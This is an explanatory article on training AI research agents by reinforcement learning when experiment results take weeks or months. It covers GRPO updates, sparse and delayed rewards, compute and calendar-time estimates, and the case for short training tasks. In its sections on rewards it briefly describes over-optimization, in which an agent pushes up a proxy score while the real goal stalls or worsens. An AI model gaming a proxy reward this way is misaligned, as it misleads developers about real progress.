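# Training AI research agents when results take weeks or months

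## How agents learn from reward and how slowly research supplies it

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. This method has greatly improved large language models at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer within seconds. A research agent is a language model that plans and runs experiments over many steps, using tools such as a code sandbox (an isolated computer for running programs). Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to research agents because an experiment can take hours, weeks or months to produce a result, each attempt is so expensive that developers can afford few, and experts may disagree about whether the result was any good.

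### Policies, episodes and rewards

The model being trained is called the *policy*. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the situation. For a language-model agent, the situation is the text so far, which consists of the instructions, the agent's earlier commands and their output. An action is the next stretch of text, often a command to a tool.

An *episode*, also called a rollout or trajectory, is one complete attempt at a task, from the instructions to the final output. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's *horizon* as the number of successive decisions it requires, not the time it takes. The agent in *T1* (2026), which uses a computer's command line, can make 300 or more tool calls per task. A task in which an agent orders one chemical assay and waits a month for the result has a horizon of only a few decisions.

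A *reward* is a number attached to an episode or to part of one. An *outcome reward* is a score given only for the real final result. A *proxy reward* is a score that developers use instead because they can get it faster or more cheaply. *Over-optimization* is training on a proxy past the point where it helps, so that the proxy score keeps rising while the real goal stops improving or gets worse. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agents that search and read the web, notes that reinforcement learning can train these agents without expert demonstrations, using only a question, a reference answer and a reliable way to compare the two, but the reward has to be cheap, stable and objective.

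A raw reward means little by itself. A score of 0.6 is excellent on a task where the policy usually gets 0.2, but poor on one where it usually gets 0.9. Training algorithms therefore use the *advantage*, how much better an episode scored than a baseline. The baseline can come from a *critic*, a second learned model that predicts the final reward partway through an episode. Critics take a lot of memory and compute because they are typically about as large as the policy.

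*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic. The policy attempts the same task several times, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. Training with 64 attempts per question raised the accuracy of DeepSeek's model on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. DeepSeek later used GRPO for its R1 reasoning model. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), one AI researcher suggested that almost all of that year's reinforcement learning on language models might have been influenced by R1.

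### One GRPO update by hand

Suppose the task is to make a training program run 10% faster without losing accuracy. The current policy attempts it four times. An automatic test gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, and only the second attempt succeeds.

The group average is (0 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.25. GRPO also uses the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around that average. Here it is the square root of (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4, or 0.433. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation.

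| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The training software then uses the text that the agent wrote in all four episodes to make a small change to the model's parameters. The change pushes up the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in attempt 2, with weight 1.73, and pushes down the probability of every token in the three failures, with weight 0.58. To keep the change small, the software limits how much credit it gives for shifting any one token's probability and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. The updated model then makes the next group of attempts.

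If all four attempts fail, each reward equals the average of 0, so every advantage is zero and the parameters do not change. The same happens if all four succeed. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove the general version for pass-or-fail rewards, leaving the two brakes out of the calculation. If *k* of *G* attempts succeed, the update points from the failed attempts towards the successful ones, and its strength is √(*k*(*G* − *k*)) / *G*. With four attempts, the strength is 0.433 for one success, reaches its maximum of 0.5 for two, and is zero for none or four. GRPO therefore learns nothing from four failed experiments with equal scores, though a human researcher might learn a good deal from them.

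Groups whose attempts all succeed or all fail are common. If the policy succeeds with probability *p*, a group of *G* attempts will do one or the other with probability *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. For four attempts, this is 12.5% when the success rate is 50%, 81% when it is 5%, and 96% when it is 1%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates for a small language model, and found that 59% of groups of four would produce no update, as would 44% of groups of eight.

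One remedy, used in *DAPO* (2025), is to discard groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and to keep sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of attempts needed to see at least one success and one failure as 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 1, where *p* is the success rate. That is 3 attempts at a 50% success rate and about 100 at 1%. A hundred attempts are manageable for a mathematics question, but much less so for a research project that takes weeks or months.

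Graded scores make exact ties rarer, but dividing by the standard deviation can amplify small random differences between them. If four attempts score 0.500, 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499, the standard deviation is about 0.0007. Dividing each score's difference from the mean by that number gives the best attempt an advantage of +1.41 and the worst −1.41. If the scores differ only because of random variation between runs, the policy takes a full-sized step in an arbitrary direction. Machine-learning experiments do vary this way, and repeating each one to average out the noise multiplies the compute needed.

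### Four difficulties that often travel together

Descriptions of long tasks tend to merge several problems. *SERO* (2026), for example, calls the rewards in such tasks "sparse or delayed" and concludes that one action's contribution is hard to infer, a difficulty that comes mainly from sparsity. In textbook reinforcement learning, delay usually means a number of steps. For research agents, clock time matters too, and it helps to keep four difficulties separate.

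A reward is *sparse* when a whole episode gets a single score. Competition mathematics has sparse rewards but few other difficulties. DeepSeek-R1 writes about 23,000 tokens on average for a problem from AIME, an American contest, and gets one score, but the check is instant, the criterion is clear and each attempt requires few resources. Sparsity makes *credit assignment*, or finding out which actions caused the final reward, hard. In the GRPO example, every token of attempt 2 got the same +1.73, including the mistakes. Zhang (2026) surveys the problem in *From Reasoning to Agentic* and finds it much worse for agents, whose episodes last from 10 to 100 or more turns and routinely reach 100,000 tokens or more. One wrong tool call at turn 3 can cause dozens of correct actions after it to receive the same penalty. Finer scoring can help without making anything faster. The test program in *T1*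 gives a separate result for each condition it checks, so a partly finished task can earn partial reward.

Delay is the time between an attempt and its score. For example, an agent might forecast the temperature in one city every morning, a month ahead. Each forecast costs almost nothing and is scored against a thermometer reading, but the score takes a month to arrive. This slows learning because updates happen one after another. If training takes 100 updates and each needs fresh attempts, one-minute tasks add under two hours of waiting, 12-hour tasks add 50 days, and month-long experiments add more than eight years, however many run in parallel. Developers can shorten the wait with *off-policy* learning, which means training the agent on episodes that an older version of the policy produced. However, the older the episodes are, the less they resemble what the current policy would do.

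A reward is *ambiguous* when it is unclear what counts as success. Two experienced scientists can read a one-paragraph research proposal in a minute, at almost no expense, and disagree about whether it is worth pursuing. More such scores would not settle the disagreement. In these cases, developers usually use a *judge*, a person or model that scores work by reading and inspecting it. The judge often follows a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. A rubric makes scores more consistent, though people may dispute the choice of criteria.

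Finally, episodes can be *costly*. An agent that tunes the speed of a training program across 10,000 chips can read the new speed as a number a minute after each change, but that minute uses about 167 chip-hours. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, treat cost and sparsity as separate problems. They estimate cost as the number of attempts in the group, times the maximum number of steps in an attempt, times the execution time of a step. Four attempts of 20 steps each, at 200 seconds per step, need about four and a half hours of execution to produce one GRPO update on one task. Running the attempts in parallel on more hardware shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total compute used.

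Research projects often have all four difficulties at once, which is probably why writers treat them as one, but the remedies differ. More money can pay for parallel attempts but cannot make a cell culture grow faster, and a rubric that splits a project into 50 graded items does not show that they are the right items to grade.

### How long real feedback takes

Published figures allow a rough ranking of research tasks by how long feedback takes. Zhou and colleagues compare two tasks at the quick end, software repair and machine-learning engineering, in which an agent builds and trains a predictive model. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *KLong*, trained an agent to replicate machine-learning papers. Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026) and OpenRSI, a benchmark project led jointly by the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and an Amazon laboratory, both set agents open-ended tasks in model development. *Closing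 the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and co-authors, 2026) reviews the prospects for agents whose hypotheses must be tested in laboratories and clinics.

| Work | What the figure measures | Figure | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repairing software | One run of the unit tests (small automatic checks on code) | Seconds | Zhou and colleagues |
| Machine-learning engineering | One execution of the code | Nearly 200 seconds on average | Zhou and colleagues |
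| Replicating a machine-learning paper | One episode | About 12 hours | Liu and colleagues |
| Improving the training program of a small language model | One episode | 24 hours on one H100 | Vals AI |
| Designing an optimizer for language models | One run of the task | 18,432 H100-hours | OpenRSI |
| Biomedical discovery | The span over which an agent must reason | Days to months | Zitnik |

The rows measure different things. The 200 seconds cover one action, and an agent takes many. Earlier projects in machine-learning engineering allowed up to 24 hours for a single task. The OpenRSI figure is an amount of computing, measured in H100-hours. One H100-hour is one hour of running an H100, an Nvidia chip for AI work.

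One of OpenRSI's sample tasks is to find a better optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training, and to test it on six models of increasing size. The task needs 18,432 H100-hours, which would take six days on 128 chips, the most that any of the six models uses. The smallest model, with 550 million parameters, trains in a little over two hours on 8 chips. The largest, with about 2.5 billion, takes almost 23 hours on 128 chips, so an agent testing an idea at that size has to wait most of a day for each result. A second sample task, further training of a 122-billion-parameter model, needs 20,864 H100-hours, and a third, on image generation, needs 5,815. OpenRSI presents all three as previews that may change.

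OpenRSI built these tasks to evaluate agents, which can be done with a few runs, but training requires many more. A GRPO group of four on the optimizer task would use 73,728 H100-hours for a single update, and a group of 64, the size in *DeepSeekMath*, would use nearly 1.2 million. If success were all-or-nothing and agents succeeded 1% of the time, getting one group with both successes and failures would take about 100 attempts and 1.8 million H100-hours. More developers can afford smaller tasks. In the Vals index, Claude Fable 5.2's attempts at the four tasks each lasted between 12 and 30 hours and cost from $294 to $443. Even at those prices, a training run with thousands of attempts would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

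Laboratory work adds delays that extra chips do not remove. Zitnik contrasts lab work with mathematics and program search, where a computer can check candidates at almost no cost, often immediately. A biomedical test is slow and expensive, and its result may answer only part of the question. Clinical trials can take years.

Uneven action durations also distort learning. Standard methods count each action as one unit of time, but Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, point out that this assumption fails for agents whose actions include training a model. If one action trains a model for a single pass through the data and another trains it for ten, the shorter action finishes more often in the same stretch of time and contributes more updates, so the policy drifts towards quick experiments whether or not they are better. *Reinforcement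 Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) corrects for this by weighting each update by the duration of its action. Tian and Yang instead penalise time deliberately, by training the agent to earn the most reward per hour. Within a fixed time limit, their small model beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 19.2% on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, and by 85.7% on NanoGPT, a language-model training task. Whether an agent should prefer quick experiments still depends on whether the valuable ones are slow, which penalising time does not determine.

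### Three views of the problem

Researchers draw different conclusions from these figures. Some think real research results are too slow and too few for agents to learn from them as they learn from mathematics and code. Others think training on short tasks is enough, because the skills an agent builds there carry over to projects that last weeks or months. Still others think developers can reward progress before the result is in, with proxy rewards from a judge, a critic or an *outcome predictor*. An outcome predictor, which some papers call a world model, is a model that predicts an experiment's result, or which of two experiments will do better, without running them.

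## The case that slow feedback is a barrier

People who think research results come too slowly to train on make three arguments, about computing power, information and calendar time. The first two have weakened because language models already trained on huge amounts of text can improve after few rounds of reinforcement learning. The calendar argument still holds for experiments that take months.

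### Effective horizon length

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing it would take to train a "transformative" AI model, one that makes the economy grow about ten times faster. One of her examples is an automated scientist that can do the hardest parts of research.

Her estimate depends heavily on the *effective horizon length*. This is how much experience a model must go through to produce one useful data point for training, which in practice means enough to tell which of two similar versions of the model is doing better. Cotra measures it in subjective seconds, where one subjective second is the work the model does in a second when it runs at human speed. Her formula is

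training compute = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^*α*

*F* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the model performs per subjective second, *H* is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and *P* is the number of parameters. Training needs *K* × *P*^*α* data points, with *K* and *α* estimated from theory and earlier training runs. The computing needed for training is proportional to *H*, so if each data point takes a thousand times longer to produce, training takes a thousand times more computing.

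One of Cotra's smaller examples shows the effect. Suppose a model has 3 billion parameters, performs 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, and has to learn unfamiliar video games as quickly as people do. With *K* = 1,700 and *α* = 0.8, it needs about 65 billion data points. Cotra estimates that training would cost roughly $200 million, assuming a one-hour horizon and a price of one dollar per 10¹⁷ FLOP. The other two rows below change only the horizon, *H*.

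| Effective horizon length | Training compute | Cost at Cotra's 2020 price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One second | 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP | $65,000 |
| One hour | 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $230 million |
| 30 days | 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP | $170 billion |

Cotra's median estimate of the compute needed to train a transformative model is about 10³¹ FLOP if the horizon is around half a minute, 3 × 10³⁴ if it is around nine hours, and 10³⁸ if it is around a year. By the formula alone, lengthening the horizon from half a minute to a month multiplies the compute by about 80,000.

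Cotra took long horizons seriously because an automated scientist would have to learn new fields with little help, about as efficiently as a person does. The standard training algorithm is far less efficient than that, so she expected that developers would have to train models to be good at learning. Natural selection produced the ability to learn in animals over generations that lasted months or years, and seeing which of two models learns better may take a comparable stretch of experience.

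She also gave the main reply, which is that a long task consists of many skills, most of which may have short horizons. In her example, an agent must learn to control a complicated body, with feedback at every step, and must also learn that walking left for 10,000 steps earns a reward. If the first skill needs *N* data points and the second needs *M*, the average horizon is (*N* × 1 + *M* × 10,000) / (*N* + *M*). If *N* is a million and *M* is a thousand, the average is about 11 steps.

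The result depends on how quickly the need for data falls as horizons lengthen. Cotra tried a model in which a fraction *q* of the data goes to skills with a one-second horizon, the same fraction of the remainder goes to ten-second skills, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 4.4 years if *q* is 0.2 and 15 minutes if *q* is 0.8. No one has measured *q* for research, and Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

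A researcher at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, came to a similar view in *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*. The researcher tentatively concludes that developers can do most of the training on short tasks, but still expects models to need a little on long ones. Putting a task's full length into the formula would therefore overestimate the compute. The researcher also doubts that anyone can measure a task's horizon well enough to make forecasts from it.

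In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) tested whether the amount of training needed grows with the horizon. In their toy task, an agent sees one handwritten digit at a time and receives a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The reward is immediate, so they created an artificial horizon, *h*, by changing the training algorithm. With *h* = 1, the algorithm credits each answer with its own reward. With *h* = 256, it credits each answer with the rewards of roughly 256 turns, nearly all of them irrelevant. The irrelevant rewards add noise, and the algorithm needs more examples to average it out.

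In theory, the number of examples needed is a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon, *h*. The researchers counted how many digits an agent had to see before it reached 99% accuracy, for horizons from 1 to 256. The counts followed this pattern closely, though less well at short horizons and in larger models. Suppose the fixed part is 1,000,000 examples and each unit of horizon adds 10,000. Lengthening the horizon from 1 to 10 raises the total by only 9%, from 1.01 million to 1.1 million, while lengthening it from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the total about ninefold, from 11 million to 101 million. Cotra's simple multiplication is therefore too pessimistic for short horizons and roughly right for very long ones. Hilton and colleagues do not know whether any realistic task is long enough for the fixed part to stop mattering.

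They also trained agents on video games. To use compute efficiently, a model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2, a complex battle game, as on the digit task with *h* = 1. A longer horizon is a plausible cause, but the two tasks differ in many other ways.

These experiments leave out much of what makes research hard. Each digit was independent of the one before, so the agent never had to explore, and the researchers did not vary how sparse or noisy the rewards were. Cotra's effective horizon is meant to include sparsity and noise, so accounting for them could raise the requirement again. The agents also started from random parameters, whereas a research agent starts from a language model that has already learned a great deal.

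Cotra's argument is about long periods of work rather than waiting. An agent that orders an assay and then does nothing for a month uses almost no compute while it waits. Cotra herself notes that if the agent acts only at the start and events then take their course, the effective horizon may be much shorter than the task.

### How much information a reward carries

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares reinforcement learning with *pretraining*, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text. He measures how much information each gives the model, in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

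In pretraining, the model predicts each token and then sees the true one. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, which is the most a model can learn from a single token. Much of the text soon becomes predictable, so Ord estimates that the model learns about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

In reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards, a model may write thousands of tokens before it receives at most one bit of information. From the length of DeepSeek-R1's answers to competition problems, Ord estimates that this training provides less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens, at least 30,000 times less than pretraining. He guesses that an episode runs to a million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour or two, which would make the gap about a millionfold. He also cites the writer Steve Newman, who points out that an agent trained on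 month-long projects would get only one bit from each.

A pass-or-fail result usually provides less than one bit of information, as Dwarkesh Patel pointed out in a November 2025 essay for his podcast, the Dwarkesh Podcast. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the result provides −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits on average. That is 1 bit when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.29 bits at a 5% success rate and 0.08 bits at 1%. An agent that succeeds at 1% of its research projects would have to finish about 12 to yield one bit. Patel adds that raising the success rate from 0.001% to 0.01% may take as much computing as raising it from 0.01% to 0.1%, so a weak model can spend most of its training at success rates so low that each attempt yields very little information.

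Graded rewards are an obvious but limited remedy. A score stored as a 32-bit number could in principle carry 32 bits, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. Noise is one reason. If random error in the scores is half as large as the real differences between attempts, and both follow a bell curve, each score carries about 1.2 bits, however many decimal places it has. A rubric with 50 independent yes-or-no items could carry at most 50 bits. Over a million tokens, that is still 60,000 times less information per token than pretraining provides.

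A better reply is that bits differ in value. Ord concedes that whether an attempt succeeded always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board hardly matters. Patel calls the rewards "Fewer bits, sure, but very valuable bits". Beren Millidge develops the idea in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), observing that reinforcement learning often takes a language model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand updates, and that large gains sometimes appear after ten updates, in which pretraining achieves almost nothing.

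Millidge also says that training a model to predict every token of its successful attempts, as in pretraining, works less well than training it with a pass-or-fail reward on the same attempts, even though token prediction supplies far more bits. He suggests that most of those bits concern incidental wording, which drowns out the part that made the attempt succeed. Millidge calls this account speculative and reports no measurements of his own, but it fits the speed of the gains better than a count of bits does.

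According to the same account, reinforcement learning can make small, precise changes to a model that can almost do the task already, but it cannot teach something that takes a great many bits, such as a language. Developers therefore do more pretraining first, on text that resembles the target behaviour, until the model succeeds often enough to learn from its attempts. Whether the problem Ord describes is a barrier for research depends on how close pretrained models already are to doing research well. Few people write down the false starts and changes of plan in a long project, so models may learn less about these from pretraining than they do about mathematics or code.

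Ord's conclusion is more modest than his title. He expects reinforcement learning to keep producing deep skill at the tasks developers choose to train, but less improvement in other areas. That would handicap a general research agent, because its developers cannot train it on every field.

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) makes a separate claim, that extra computing raises scores less when used for reinforcement learning than when used to answer each question. Ord estimated both effects from charts that OpenAI had published for its early reasoning models. Multiplying the computing used to answer each question by 100 raised scores on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%. Multiplying the computing used for reinforcement learning by 100 raised them only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, he calculates, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times as much computing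 to raise scores from 20% to 80%.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes this because the slopes come from a few points on charts that mostly lack numbers, and because better training algorithms can steepen them. In one smaller-scale comparison, an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Epoch AI also estimates that the price of running a model at a fixed level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. On a set of hard mathematics problems, reaching about 27% accuracy took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December, and the cost fell by about two thirds.

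Epoch AI's price estimate is for using models after training. It should partly apply to training too, because an agent has to run to produce episodes. But cheaper tokens do not add information to each result, and they do not reduce the cost of laboratory work or of training another model, which is the main expense in some episodes.

### Elapsed time

Cotra noted that long horizons can also make training take too long. If each data point took years of subjective time, she wrote, developers would have to run the model much faster than human speed. An agent can think or play a simulated game at a thousand times human speed, but it cannot grow cells or run a clinical trial any faster.

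In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called Faraday with 659 updates, each based on 80 episodes. Episodes were limited to 30 minutes for the first 382 updates and one hour after that. If every episode had used its full time and each update had waited for the one before, the episodes would have taken 19.5 days. The same 659 updates would take 12.6 years with one-week episodes and 165 years with three-month episodes.

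These figures already assume that the 80 episodes in each batch run at the same time, so adding machines would not reduce them. Longer episodes would also need far more computing power. The run had 52,720 episodes, and each could use one seventh of an H200, a recent Nvidia chip, for its experiments. If every episode lasted a week, the experiments alone would use about 1.3 million H200-hours.

Developers can save time by overlapping the updates, so that some machines produce episodes while others train the model on finished ones. The drawback is that training becomes off-policy, because the policy changes while an episode is in progress. Falck and colleagues accepted episodes that were at most three to six updates out of date, depending on the stage of training. With such a limit, roughly three to six updates can take place during one episode. The table applies this range to longer episodes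 and shows how out of date the episodes would have to be for training to finish within a year.

| Episode length | Updates one after another | Overlapping updates, 3–6 out of date | Staleness needed to finish in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30–60 minutes (the actual run) | 19.5 days | 3–7 days | None |
| One week | 12.6 years | 2–4 years | About 13 updates |
| Three months | 165 years | 27–55 years | About 165 updates |

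Week-long episodes look difficult but conceivable. Three-month episodes would need training methods that work with data dozens of times more out of date than in this run.

Older data is harder to use because the algorithm has to correct for changes in the policy. If the old policy chose a token with probability 0.2 and the current policy would choose it with probability 0.1, the algorithm weights that token by the ratio of the current probability to the old one, which is 0.5. This correction is called *importance sampling*. Correcting exactly for a whole episode means multiplying the ratios for all its tokens, so small differences compound. If each ratio is 1.01, the product over 1,000 tokens is about 21,000, and a single episode can dominate the update. Developers therefore cap extreme ratios or discard those tokens, which makes training more stable but leaves part of the error uncorrected.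 In the Faraday run, the software ignored any token whose ratio fell below 0.3 or above 4.

Language models are unusually sensitive to mismatches between the model that generated the data and the model being trained. Millidge notes that earlier game-playing agents learned well from stores of old episodes, while language-model training can collapse because of tiny numerical differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model. He suggests that a pretrained model is so finely tuned that almost any update in a slightly wrong direction damages it. A game-playing agent starts untrained, so it has less existing ability to lose.

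Falck and colleagues saw one such collapse when they restarted training from a late version of Faraday without a feature that gave some steps of an episode more credit than others. The reward collapsed about 50 updates later. The gap between the policy that generated the episodes and the policy in training began to widen before the collapse and eventually grew a hundredfold. They say such a gap often precedes collapses. The test changed how the algorithm assigned credit but did not vary the age of the episodes, so it does not show how much staleness a run can tolerate.

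Developers could instead make fewer updates, each based on more episodes. If ten updates were enough, as in the fastest cases that Millidge describes, training would take ten weeks with week-long episodes and two and a half years with three-month ones. But those fast gains come on tasks that the model can nearly do already. Keeping the total at about 52,000 episodes would also mean running more than 5,000 projects at once. A data centre could do that with enough money, but very few laboratories could.

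### Learning from a few long projects

In *What comes next with reinforcement learning* (June 2025), Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, estimated that a typical training episode in mathematics or code took 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. He expected harder tasks, whose feedback takes hours or days, to need 1 million to 100 million tokens per episode.

In Lambert's optimistic case, algorithms become able to assign credit across millions of tokens from one final reward, and stable enough to use out-of-date episodes as they arrive from many places at once. Reinforcement learning suits this arrangement because the machines that run the agent and the machines that train it need to communicate less often than machines do in pretraining. Lambert also has a precedent in mathematics, where many researchers once expected that progress would require a reward for each step of reasoning,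 but simpler methods that scored only the final answer did better.

He first questions whether companies were training on long tasks at all. He interprets OpenAI's description of Deep Research, an agent that writes reports from web sources, to mean that OpenAI trained it on the separate skills it combines. He also argues that reinforcement learning works when a model can try many similar problems many times. In robotics and games, researchers get those repetitions by running thousands of simulations in parallel. The harder and more realistic the task, the less often an agent can repeat it. Sparser rewards may also worsen over-optimization, because the algorithm can alter many intermediate steps in ways that are hard to notice.

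Lambert was "slightly on the side of pessimism", mainly because he thought the problem was starting to resemble complex robotics, where training a system from start to finish by reinforcement learning is not the leading method. Later work has weakened part of his case. Faraday learned from episodes lasting up to an hour, and the KLong agent trained on paper-replication tasks that take about 12 hours. Both used tasks that developers could repeat many times on ordinary chips, so his point about repetition still applies to research that needs a laboratory or a very large training run.

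In his November 2025 essay, Patel asks why people cope so much better with few attempts. He gives the example of an entrepreneur who has started several companies. She has learned a lot, but very little of it came from whether her last company succeeded. She noticed how customers reacted, which hires worked out and which of her assumptions were wrong, and changed her picture of the world as she went. Patel says it is unclear what the equivalent would be in machine learning.

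A three-month project produces error messages, measurements and surprising plots every day. The agent reads these and can use them during the episode. But in a basic GRPO update, the training signal is the final score, and any lesson that did not affect that score is lost when the episode ends. Lambert doubts that existing methods will solve this problem. He thinks that building a model that permanently updates itself from experience would take an unpredictable scientific breakthrough, but that letting a model look up its past conversations could serve many of the same purposes.

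Comparisons between people and AI need care because people do not start from nothing. Hilton and colleagues roughly estimated that a person would need 50 to 500 hours of Dota 2 to match an agent trained on 5 billion interactions, which would make the person 100 to 1,000 times more efficient. But the agent began with random parameters, while the person already knew how to see, plan and play games. The researchers expected a smaller gap for pretrained models, and the quick gains Millidge describes are consistent with this. The entrepreneur's lessons may also be wrong, because she has seen only a few companies and cannot rerun any of them.

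Patel (2026) was still sceptical in *The sample efficiency black hole*. He defines sample efficiency as how much data a learner needs in a field before it can work there competently, and doubts that training has become much more efficient in the last few years. He credits recent progress more to wider and better training data. If he is right, progress in mathematics and code is weak evidence for progress in slow research, because developers can produce thousands of new problems in those fields, while each new laboratory result still takes weeks or months.

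## The case that short training tasks are enough

Some researchers think developers can train research agents without running tens of thousands of month-long episodes, which they agree nobody can do. In their view, pretraining efficiently supplies most of what an agent needs to know. Reinforcement learning on tasks that take minutes or hours then makes the agent reliable at the skills it will use for most of a long project, such as coding, debugging, reading results and choosing the next test. Once it is reliable at each of these, developers can let it run for longer, perhaps after a little training on long tasks.

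### A short average horizon

Cotra's effective horizon length is an average over all of a model's training data. Early readers of her report pointed out that if most of the training is pretraining, where each data point counts as about a second, a developer can add some very long tasks without changing the average much.

OpenAI trained its 2020 model GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens. Count each token as one second of experience, and suppose the developer adds 10,000 episodes of a month each, or about 2.6 million seconds. The average horizon is then

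(300 billion × 1 + 10,000 × 2.6 million) / (300 billion + 10,000) ≈ 1.09 seconds

The month-long episodes add only about 9% to the total experience. A million of them would raise the average to nearly 10 seconds, so the argument works only if training requires few long episodes. It also addresses only the concern about computing, not those about calendar time and laboratory costs.

Cotra's long horizons rested on the idea that the first transformative systems would need to learn new fields efficiently. By 2022 she thought they might not need to, since models that only sped up AI development could have an enormous effect, and short tasks might be enough to train such models. She noted that most of the reasoning behind code is visible in the code itself, while a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation behind it. Pretraining may therefore help more with software than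 with laboratory science.

### Dividing a long project

Cotra now works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities. METR expresses an AI model's ability as a *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. This differs from the effective horizon length, which describes training.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) argues that longer tasks are easier to divide. Several people cannot usefully share an hour of debugging, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A day of programming is a little easier to divide, though the parts still affect one another. In a month-long project, one person can build an online shop's checkout page while another builds its inventory panel. Cotra suggests that most projects of many person-months may be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks.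 If so, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some agents assigning the work, others doing it, and written records replacing memory.

She doubts this would fully work. People do better when they have a sense of the whole project, and dividing six months of work into tasks that can be done without it might itself take two months.

We can judge how well a project divides by imagining a relay of people who each work on it for a week, leave notes and never return. If the relay could finish without too much extra work, the project requires little more than the skills needed for week-long tasks, however many years it would take one person. A relay works well for rewriting an existing program, because each newcomer can pick a failing test, see how the original program behaves and fix the difference. But the relay would struggle with a project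 that depends on a hunch someone has built up over months.

Experience with current agents fits this pattern. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes giving agents two software projects that would each take 3 to 30 person-years. With an hour or two of initial guidance and occasional reminders, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. On a hard AI research problem, where they had to improve something people had already optimised well, they made between a few days' and slightly over a week's progress. They were bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

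Greenblatt's explanation is that a software agent can write a set of tests and keep working until its program passes them, so it can usually recover from a bad decision. His results show that agents can sustain long work when checks are quick and easy to run. They don't show whether short training tasks produced that ability, because that depends on what the models' developers trained them on.

### Reliability and longer runs

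Suppose a project takes *n* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *s*, and any error ruins the project. The agent finishes with probability *s*^*n*. It has an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99% per step, and 693 steps at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets the agent complete projects about ten times longer with the same odds, and a developer can work on the error rate with tasks of only a few steps.

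Repairing errors has the same effect as avoiding them. If the agent notices and fixes a share *r* of its errors, the chance that a step ruins the project falls to (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*).

| Error rate per step | Share of errors repaired | Steps the agent has an even chance of completing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None | 69 |
| 1% | 90% | 693 |
| 1% | 99% | 6,931 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 6,931 |

An agent that repaired every error could continue indefinitely. Greenblatt thinks agents are already approaching this on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, and that each doubling of the task length they can handle in this area is now easier than the one before.

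METR's broader collection of software tasks gives less support to that idea. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 of these tasks. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but beyond that it rose by a roughly constant amount each time task length doubled. A tenfold increase in length from 3 minutes to 30 therefore added much less difficulty than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Greenblatt's claim is about a narrower class of tasks, so he and Fithian may both be right, but research often lacks the easy checks that his argument depends on.

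The calculation also treats errors as independent and assumes that the agent can notice them. In research, one wrong assumption can affect hundreds of later steps, all of which look fine.

### How OpenAI may have trained Deep Research

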